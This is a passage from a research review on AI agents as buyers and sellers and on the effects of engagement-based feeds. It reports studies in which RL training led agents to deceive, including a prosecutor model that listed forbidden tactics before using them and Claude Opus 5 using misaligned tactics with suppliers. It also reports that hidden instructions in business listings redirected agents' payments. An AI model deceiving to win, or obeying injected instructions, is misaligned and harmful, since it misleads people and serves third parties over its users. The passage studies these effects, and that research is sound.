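- Telling the prosecutor which tactics were forbidden helped at first, but the effect faded during training. Its written reasoning sometimes listed the prohibited tactics just before it used them.
- Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half. The prosecutor's persuasiveness then grew by only about a quarter.
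- Starting from honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini and adding the penalty gave the best compromise, with 60–72% fewer forbidden tactics and a 31–49% gain in persuasiveness.
- Training the prosecutor to recognise invented claims made it almost perfect at spotting them, yet it used forbidden tactics about as often as before.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found a much smaller effect. Agents deceived in 21% of cases before training and in 23–25% after training directed at business goals. Fifty steps of reinforcement learning, half as many as in the Old Bailey experiment, made no clear difference. Even so, a rise from 21% to 25% is a relative increase of 19%, close to El and Zou's figures for election disinformation, and the rise of four percentage points is larger than any in their table.

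These experiments do not show what the same training would do to the strongest models. Size alone does not seem to prevent the behaviour. Wei and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get lower prices from suppliers.

### A preference for machine-written text

When a model chooses, as a user agent does, it may not like what people like. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models pairs of texts about the same thing, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would recommend. The material was 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The same five models wrote and chose: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Every pair appeared in both orders. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-written text:

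| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

If machine-written text were simply better, people should prefer it about as often as models do. For products, the gap between the two rates is too large to dismiss, even though only 13 research assistants provided the human judgements, six for each type of item. The film comparison is harder to interpret because the models wrote their summaries from the title and year alone, so the human and machine summaries could differ in content as well as style.

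Laurito and colleagues describe the effect as possible discrimination against humans. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that no text was labelled with who wrote it, so the models may be responding to something other than AI authorship. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) used the original data to test whether each model favoured its own prose, choosing it more often than the other models' choices would predict. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than predicted, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Any such effect is therefore small next to the 53-point gap between models and people on GPT-4's product descriptions.

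This is convenient for sellers, since a single machine-friendly text would work on every model. Żatuchin, who runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, acknowledges that the question is relevant to its business, but the calculations use public data.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with people on newer ones. Some indirect evidence suggests that models still have similar preferences. Żatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues in which 79–84% of the rules that predict what AI search engines favour were common to Gemini, GPT and Claude.

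Search software can have the same bias before any chatbot is involved. Retrievers, the programs that find candidate documents for a query, often rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reviews several explanations, including that retrievers favour text whose words are easy to predict. It also proposes that retrievers can learn the bias from their training examples of relevant and irrelevant passages. If the relevant passages happen to share surface features with machine-written text, the retriever learns to score passages with those features higher.

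### Order, badges and price

Factors other than wording can also sway a user agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), models shopped on a mock website that showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, badges and number of reviews, in 500 arrangements for each of eight product categories.

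If all eight products were identical and position made no difference, each position would get 12.5% of purchases. The first two columns of figures below follow from the published estimates for identical products. The last two assume a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Model | Best place | Share at best place | Share at bottom right | With "Overall Pick" badge | With "Sponsored" badge |
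|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | 5% | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top left | 37% | 4% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | 12% | 42.6% | 7.9% |

Telling the models to ignore position had little effect, and position still mattered when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row before an update and the top row after it. A model update could therefore suddenly reduce a seller's sales even if the product, the shop and the customers stayed the same.

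How much this costs the user depends on how else the products differ. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that models chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. When prices were equal, every model almost always chose it. In the price-sensitive models, position acted mostly as a tie-breaker. First place was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a slightly cheaper rival could overcome it. Position seriously distorted the choices of the worse models, with first place worth 14% of the price for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, two models that responded little to price.

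Newer models still show order effects, but in different directions. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between software tools. Given two neutral descriptions, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first in 80–97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%. When there were five tools, DeepSeek, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini always picked the tool whose description had the most sales talk, wherever it appeared, and Claude picked it 47% of the time.

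In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), which used a longer list of songs, most models spread their choices nearly evenly over the 48 positions, and people favoured early positions more than the models did. Replacing human shoppers with user agents could therefore make position matter more or less, depending on the model and the task.

### Magentic Marketplace

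The items in these tests are simply listed on a page, whereas *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which the sellers are AI agents too. A customer's agent searches for businesses and messages their agents, which reply and send priced proposals. The customer's agent then pays for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer benefits only if the purchase includes every requested item and amenity, and benefits more the lower the price.

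When the search function supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

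Speed had the strongest effect on which proposals customers' agents accepted. They took the first one they received in 60–100% of cases, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. By comparison, the order of search results had little effect on the leading models' choices. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell.

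Accepting the first offer is sensible if later ones are no better, so the acceptance rate alone does not prove that customers lose out. The drop in customers' benefit as lists get longer is better evidence, though Bansal and colleagues only suggest that hasty acceptance contributes to it. Hasty acceptance may also be easy to fix, for instance with a market rule that releases all proposals at the same time.

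Fake awards and invented customer numbers also increased payments to dishonest businesses when the customer's agent was GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B. Hidden instructions in a business's description could redirect all payments from those two models and from GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations, which suggests that newer models are harder to manipulate. But it was also among the models most inclined to take the first proposal, so better resistance to manipulation doesn't necessarily fix that bias. The newest models tested are from 2025, but the code is public, so anyone could rerun the tests with current ones.

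### When writers learn from selectors

The effects studied in these two lines of research form a feedback loop. Models that write text learn what the models that select text favour, their output fills the web and the shops, and the next selecting models learn from that output.

In several experiments, a writer adapts to a selector that stays the same. In El and Zou's, GPT-4o-mini made every choice. They point out that a simulated customer is realistic in a market where AI agents do the buying. Allouah and colleagues showed a seller's agent how well each product sold to AI shoppers, then had it rewrite a product description once, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of cases, but in one of the others it was 23.6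 points.

Experiments on search engines add repeated rounds and competing writers. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which language models revise their documents each round after seeing how the previous versions ranked. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) entered such models in ranking contests against students, and the best methods did well. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) tested document-writing agents against three kinds of ranker, including language models. *RLRF* (2025) comes closest to the full loop because the writing model learns from the rankings, although the ranker does not learn from what the model writes. The model is trained on pairs of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked versions of a document, and in one setting several copies of it compete over many rounds.

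The work on retrievers offers a mechanism for the second half. If shoppers' agents choose machine-written listings and a shop trains its ranker on those purchases, the ranker would learn to favour features of machine-written text. Sellers' models would then learn from the new ranking to exaggerate those features.

Whether this feedback keeps growing depends on two numbers. Let $a$ be how much writers increase their use of a feature when selectors' preference for it rises by one unit, and $b$ how much the next selectors' preference rises when writers' use of it rises by one unit. The loop gain over a full cycle is $ab$. Existing experiments provide limited evidence about $a$ and almost none about $b$, and nobody appears to have measured the whole loop.

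The loop might well stop by itself, because sounding like a machine gives no seller an advantage once every listing is machine-written. But sellers would still be competing, and the next advantage might come from invented details or the exaggerated descriptions in Zheng and colleagues' model.

An experiment could retrain writers and selectors in turn for several generations to test whether this loop makes invented claims increase faster. A second group of writers would face a selector that never changes. In each generation, the same people would judge the texts and check them against the sources. Both groups of writers would be under equal pressure to win, so if invented claims increased faster in the group with retrained selectors, the loop would be responsible.

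## Field experiments on people's feeds

Experiments on real people's feeds show fairly clearly that ranking by engagement changes what people see. Researchers also test whether seeing different content changes people, and those results depend on what the researchers altered, for how long, and which attitudes they measured.

### What people see

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. They then showed each person both sets, mixed in random order, and asked questions about each tweet.

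Tweets from the engagement-based feed were more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents than those from the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Their authors also seemed angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average engagement-ranked tweet would seem angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. After reading the engagement-ranked tweets, people felt slightly better about their own political side and somewhat worse about the other.

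People also said whether they wanted to see more tweets of each kind. They slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. So for political tweets, stated and revealed preferences differ, as they can in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

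A few months later, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, compared the first 100 posts in each of X's two feeds for several hundred users. Posts in the algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The mix of posts differed too:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
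| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The halving of news is the closest these experiments come to showing that engagement displaces depth. News is an imperfect measure of depth, because a news post can be just a headline, while activists can post long arguments.

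Outside researchers who study X do not control its algorithm, which the company can change during an experiment. They can avoid this problem on Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone build a feed. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Brady and colleagues built three Bluesky feeds and randomly assigned 2,000 users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. One feed imitated the engagement-based ranking of X and Meta, one was reverse-chronological, and one, called "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of the most extreme users.

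Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the 80% figure may apply only to moral outrage. Either way, amplification by the same kind of ranking grew considerably within two months, so an audit covering only a quiet period could underestimate it.

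The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and its users enjoyed Bluesky more after the election. According to Kellogg Insight, the feed only reduced the prominence of the loudest accounts and made no decisions about content. But according to the university, it also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If the university is right, some of the fall in toxicity was built into the feed's design and is not a finding about extreme users.

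### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based one.

The drawback is that almost all of the reduction in hostile tweets came from tweets attacking the reader's own side, while the share attacking the other side stayed about the same. The new selection also made no significant difference to how people felt about either side after reading, compared with the engagement-based feed.

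When two tweets had the same preference score, Milli and colleagues put the less hostile one first instead of choosing at random. This sharply reduced hostile content without increasing tweets from the reader's own side. The study had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by an engagement-based algorithm. A platform could choose from thousands, so it might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to read.

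### Turning the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, which lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw. Other experiments removed reshared posts, reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. None of the experiments detectably changed polarisation.

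*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* criticises Guess and colleagues for not accounting for temporary emergency changes that Facebook made to its ranking after the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. Because of these changes, the comparison group, who kept the ranked feed, had an unusually restrained version of it for part of the experiment. This could have made the two groups' experiences more alike.

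Gauthier and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on people's history with the algorithm. In 2023 they paid 4,965 X users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. This switched the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

Switching the algorithm on moved some opinions to the right. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Negative views of Volodymyr Zelensky were also more common among those who switched, at 40.9% compared with 33.4%. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in either direction, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

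This is probably because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Of those who switched it on, 11.7% followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, whose posts then filled their chronological feed, so part of the algorithm's influence remained.

This is evidence from real users for the problem that Lum and Lazovich simulated, in which past rankings shape the baseline used to measure amplification. It also means that finding no effect from switching an algorithm off is only weak evidence that the algorithm never had one. But the participants who started on the chronological feed, only 24% of the total, had chosen it themselves. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but these users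 might also differ in ways the survey did not measure.

### Removing hostility from the feed

A chronological feed still contains plenty of political hostility. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes down some people's X feeds and up others'. Moving them down reduced affective polarisation by about 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree feeling scale.

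People also rated their anger 5.1 points lower on questions within the feed when they saw fewer hostile posts, and 5.1 points higher when they saw more. Sadness changed in the same directions. Emotions did not differ significantly after the experiment, so these effects were probably short-lived. People visited X about as often as before.

In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that a ranker could demote hostile posts without losing much engagement. But Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which toxic content increased engagement. The results may differ because toxicity and partisan animosity are different categories.

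Liu and colleagues tested slanted recommendations in experiments with 7,851 people on a video site built to resemble YouTube. They found only limited effects on political opinions. Because exposure was short, the experiments are better evidence against rapid persuasion than against gradual change over months of viewing.

The results for affective polarisation fit together better when arranged by what the researchers changed:

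| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | Chronological feed | Up to three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm switched on or off | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Fewer hostile posts | Ten days | Down 2.1 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Five alternative rankings | Up to about four months before the last survey | Down 1.5 degrees |

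Switching between a platform's existing feeds left polarisation unchanged, while feeds designed to reduce it had small effects. Ranking may therefore still affect polarisation, but these experiments do not show that platforms' existing algorithms caused it.

### What people think others believe

A feed can also mislead people about one another without changing their own views. On Bluesky, users of the engagement-based feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other party. They were also worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the published accounts disagree on whether they guessed too high or too low. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought their network was less tolerant of toxicity than it was, perhaps because they saw so many arguments about toxic posts.

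These misperceptions did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made moral and emotional political posts seem more normal than they were, which made people more willing to post such content. The results may differ because the simulation measured intentions, which are easy to express, while the Bluesky study measured behaviour in front of real acquaintances.

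In the simulation, bridging-based ranking, which favours content valued on both sides of a divide, reduced moral and emotional content. This led to the opposite error, with people underestimating how common some of that content was.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, by Stray and colleagues, was the first experiment to directly compare the social effects of several alternative rankings on several platforms. Researchers submitted ideas for rankings to a competition, and the three winners ran on Facebook, X and Reddit alongside two rankings the organisers chose. When a participant opened a feed, a browser extension sent about the first 50 posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered version. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back in their original order, so all participants had the same delay.

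The five rankings worked as follows:

- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if a classifier found qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning in them.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage down.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy party stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration.
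- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that GPT-4o-mini predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The table shows their effects, with polarisation and user experience in standard deviations and time in minutes per day. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

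| Ranking | Polarisation | User experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

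Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move the average person from the 50th percentile to the 49th on a bell curve. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's growth of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so the reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth.

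The 1.5-degree estimate is less certain than the result for the overall index. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of about 0.1, so only the index, which also includes questions about friendship across party lines, passes the usual 5% test. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, which is encouraging, but Stray and colleagues compared all five with the same control group, so an unfavourable chance shift in that group would make every ranking look good.

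Diverse Approval is the purest example of bridging-based ranking, and it had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. The small estimate may reflect how the researchers implemented it. They used GPT-4o-mini to predict what each side would like, and nobody systematically checked the predictions against the opinions of real Republicans and Democrats. The differences between rankings are also too small for this experiment to establish which is best.

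An index of participants' experience, based on questions about useful information, meaningful connections and harmful content, fell by an average of 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts to the feed, and Challenging Stereotypes also removed posts that people may have valued. Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

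General mental well-being did not change. The interval excludes an average effect of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on well-being when they switched X's algorithm on or off.

The project lasted six months, but the final survey came about four months after the earliest rankings began and about three months after the others. An earlier survey, just before the election, had more respondents, but three of the five rankings had been running for only about a month or less. The polarisation result therefore reflects weeks to months of exposure, and no survey tested whether it lasted after people's normal feeds returned.

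The participants were also unusual. More than 250,000 people began the screening process, and 9,386 made it into the final sample. All of them did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension could not change what they saw on their phones, which probably weakened its effect on attitudes.

### Whether engagement suffered

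The project's own summary has the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The published totals for time spent give that claim only limited support:

| Platform | Change in minutes per day | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | −7% |
| X | +0.32 | +11% |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −11% |
| All three combined | −0.19 | −2% |

The combined estimate is negative, with a 95% interval from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of 0.3%. The interval is consistent with no loss but does not establish it. Counts of likes, comments and other actions support the claim of no loss better, because they rose slightly overall, though the rise could be due to chance.

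No company owns all three platforms, so a gain on X would not compensate Facebook for losing 7% of its users' desktop time. That would be an enormous loss to a company that measures changes of a hundredth of a percent, as TikTok does. X's managers, however, would have a commercial reason to try at least some of these rankings.

The time figures also appear to reflect only two of the five rankings. The totals for all five match those for the two Uprank Bridging rankings almost exactly, whereas a simple average across the five would give a rise on X of about 0.13 minutes instead of 0.32. A likely cause is that the statistical model compares people with the same start date. The control group's assigned start date generally matched that of those two rankings, while the other three began a month later and so had few controls. The polarisation figure does not have this problem.

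The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking comes closest to the result described in the title. It reduced polarisation, and its effect on user experience was close to zero. Combined time fell by less than 1%, though the interval includes a loss of about 4%. With Diverse Approval, another bridging ranking, people spent about 17% less time on X.

Some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook. Time on Facebook fell overall, but barely changed among participants who had not used X before the experiment. This is consistent with people who used both sites moving from Facebook to X, although people who did not use X may also differ in other ways. Because the extension changed all three feeds at once, the experiment cannot show whether X's feed became more attractive or Facebook's less so.

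### When the ranker learns from the experiment

Most of these studies treat the ranker as fixed, but it keeps learning during an experiment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign that seems to have taught a ranker the opposite of what its designers intended.

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one such video, so the campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in that user's daily feed.

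Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treatment group during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues explain this as forced exploration. The ranker had been showing some people too little celebrity content to predict whether they would like it. The campaign supplied the missing data, the ranker adjusted their feeds, and the new feeds kept them watching. In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, exploration corrected a ranker's mistakes and users took more of what it recommended, but here the better predictions may have kept people awake.

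In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in the feed rose by 3.9% relative to the control group, while the share of books videos fell by 2.4% and that of current affairs videos by 1.3%. These changes were small, but they favoured entertainment over more demanding material, although nobody at the platform had asked for this shift.

The category data only partly fit the explanation. If the ranker had discovered an interest in celebrities, celebrity entertainment should have gained the most, but its share rose by only 0.6%. Alternatively, people who stay up later may see more of what the platform usually shows at night, because its ranker takes the time of day into account. Luo and colleagues did not observe the model's internal updates, so they infer the learning from its results.

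The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole increase, one short video led the people who received it because of the boost to spend about 93% more time on the app at night. The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but it remains uncertain why the increase was so large.

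A short feed experiment can miss what happens after the ranker retrains. A team that stopped measuring when the campaign ended would have missed two months of extra use. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a break reminder could be used to detect impulsive viewing. A test of such a reminder would need to keep the ranker from learning from people's responses, or at least measure what it learned.

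### What happens when everyone's feed changes

Most of these experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals and leave the rest of the platform unchanged. They can measure how a person responds to different posts, but not how the posts themselves would change if everyone had the new ranking.

An invented example shows what experiments on individual feeds miss. Suppose a calmer feed directly reduces a person's polarisation by 1.5 degrees, and calmer people write calmer posts, so that each one-degree fall in average polarisation reduces everyone's by another half a degree. The loop gain is then 0.5, and if the whole platform adopts the feed, the total reduction is $1.5/(1-0.5) = 3$ degrees.

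| Share of users with the new feed | Reduction, new feed | Reduction, old feed | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.65 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 3 | no such users | no comparison possible |

The experiment measures 1.5 degrees in both of the first two rows. In the second row, the calmer posts help the control group as much as the treatment group, so the comparison between the groups leaves out their effect. A larger experiment of the same kind would measure the 1.5 more precisely but would still not capture the half of the effect that comes from the calmer posts.

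Luo and colleagues describe a similar problem with shared models. The platform's ranker learns from all its users, so responses from the treatment group can change the control group's feeds. This makes the measured difference smaller than the campaign's full effect. Luo and colleagues expect the bias to be limited because only 10% of users were in the treatment group.

An individual-level experiment can also overstate the benefit. If the gain in the example were −0.5, because some people responded to calmer feeds by posting more provocatively to get noticed, the total reduction would be only 1 degree.

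Stray and colleagues expect platform-wide effects to be larger than the effects they measured, partly because less polarised people share less polarising material. The Bluesky results cast some doubt on this, since eight weeks of a very different feed did not significantly change what people posted or shared. They do not rule out a small change per person that adds up across a large network.

Creators' responses are harder to predict. These experiments leave them out almost entirely, because a journalist with only a handful of participants in their audience has no reason to write differently. If a whole platform rewarded constructive posts, some creators would presumably write more of them. Others would learn which phrases the classifier counts as compassion or curiosity and add them to the same attacks, much as creators in Immorlica and colleagues' model add tricks to gain engagement. Milli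 and colleagues point out that if years of engagement ranking have already led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed is angrier too, so comparing it with the ranked feed underestimates the existing algorithm's full effect.

Stray and colleagues' experiment may misjudge how much engagement a platform would lose by changing its ranking alone. They changed three sites at once, so a participant who disliked the new Facebook feed found the same kind of ranking on X. If only Facebook adopted it, users could leave for unchanged rivals, and Facebook might lose more of their time than the experiment suggests. The rivals' rankers would then learn from the data those extra hours produced. But some participants may have moved to the unmodified apps on their phones, in which case the experiment overstates the loss.

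Changes to a whole platform, such as Facebook's in 2018, include all of these effects but usually lack a control group. A compromise is to randomise whole communities whose members mostly read one another, so that both readers and writers get the new ranking. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open recommender software for Bluesky and related apps, which could allow such a test without a large company's permission. The test would need many communities, because even with 9,386 individuals the effect on polarisation was only just large enough to detect.

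## Audits and records of deployed recommenders

Audits record what a recommender shows without changing it, whereas field experiments change people's feeds and measure the effect. Researchers can also compare a platform before and after a change, or read internal documents that courts have made public. These methods cover the creators and rival companies that most field experiments leave out, but they are worse at establishing what caused an effect.

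### What to compare a feed with

Auditors usually express amplification as a ratio. For a group of accounts or a type of content $x$,

$$A(x) = \frac{\text{impressions of } x \text{ in the ranked feed}}{\text{impressions of } x \text{ in the baseline feed}},$$

where an impression is one person seeing one item. A ratio above 1 means that ranking gives $x$ extra reach. Lum and Lazovich's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains what a reverse-chronological baseline can hide.

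Take an invented example. A group of accounts gets 300 of every 1,000 impressions in the ranked feed and 200 in the chronological one, so the ratio is 1.5. But suppose that half of those 200 come from followers whom the accounts gained because earlier rankings favoured them. Without that history, the chronological feed would have given them 100, and

$$\frac{300}{100} = \frac{300}{200} \times \frac{200}{100} = 1.5 \times 2 = 3.$$

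An audit with today's chronological feed as its baseline measures the 1.5 and misses the 2.

In Lum and Lazovich's simulation, the ranker gives a few accounts a boost unrelated to relevance, and users follow each account they see in their feed with a probability of 5%. After 50 rounds, the researchers measure the ratio over the next five. If the boost is constant throughout, the ratio is about 1, however strong the boost. If the ranking had been neutral before the measurement, a strong boost would have produced a ratio of about 4. A platform that had favoured the same accounts for years would therefore pass the test. If it had favoured them heavily and then cut the boost to a small one, the ratio would fall below 1, and an auditor might conclude that the ranking penalised accounts it still favoured.

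Real people choose whom to follow more carefully than this, so the figure of 4 can't be used to estimate the size of the problem on a real platform. The mechanism is real, though, since Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed whom people followed.

An audit can remove the effect of past rankings on whom a user follows by choosing the followed accounts in advance. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) examines what people would see if they followed comparable leading politicians from every party in the German parliament. Using the public posts of 436 politicians, it finds that X's default feed showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Engagement explains part of the imbalance, and unknown factors related to party explain some of the rest. This method does not remove the effect of past rankings on how many likes each politician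 now attracts.

Thorburn, Stray and Bengani have objected that "amplification" is ambiguous, as Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*. The same feed can amplify something by one definition and suppress it by another. Suppose that 30% of someone's feed is about politics:

| Baseline | Politics in the baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Posts picked at random from the platform | 10% | 3 |
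| Reverse-chronological feed | 20% | 1.5 |
| What this person would pick from everything available | 40% | 0.75 |

All three figures are invented, but each baseline is reasonable. The last baseline is close to the definition that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues prefer. It reflects the worry that a feed gives people things they do not value, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody browses everything available.

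Lum and Lazovich would drop the baseline for some purposes. An auditor concerned about harmful content can count how many people see it. An auditor concerned about unequal reach can measure that inequality, and check separately that people still like what they see. If a law forbids "amplification" without naming a baseline, a court has to choose one from the table.

### Automated accounts on TikTok

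In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run automated accounts (bots) and record what a platform shows them. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (Baumann, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of TikTok's For You feed that used 42 bots between June and August 2024. Each bot was assigned an interest in gaming, food or both, and watched about 3,000 videos over a week. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each video as matching that interest or not, based on its description and hashtags. The bot liked each matching video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. It scrolled on from any other video after 5–10% of its length.

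TikTok picked up the interests quickly:

| Bot's interest | Videos watched before reinforcement began | Matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% |

Most bots reached the turning point within 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of viewing. Around that point, the share of gaming videos in the gaming bots' feeds rose by about 0.9 percentage points with each video. *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026), the version published in *EPJ Data Science*, reports the same rapid reinforcement.

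The amount of amplification is harder to estimate than its speed, again because of the baseline. The researchers wanted to compare against bots with no interests, but had to use the other bots because TikTok detected and removed those. Food made up an average of 2.7% of videos in the first five gaming bots' feeds, and the food bots saw about 19 times that share. This overstates the effect, because gaming videos had crowded out other topics in those feeds. Food made up nearly 7% of the non-gaming videos, which lowers the estimate to about eight times.

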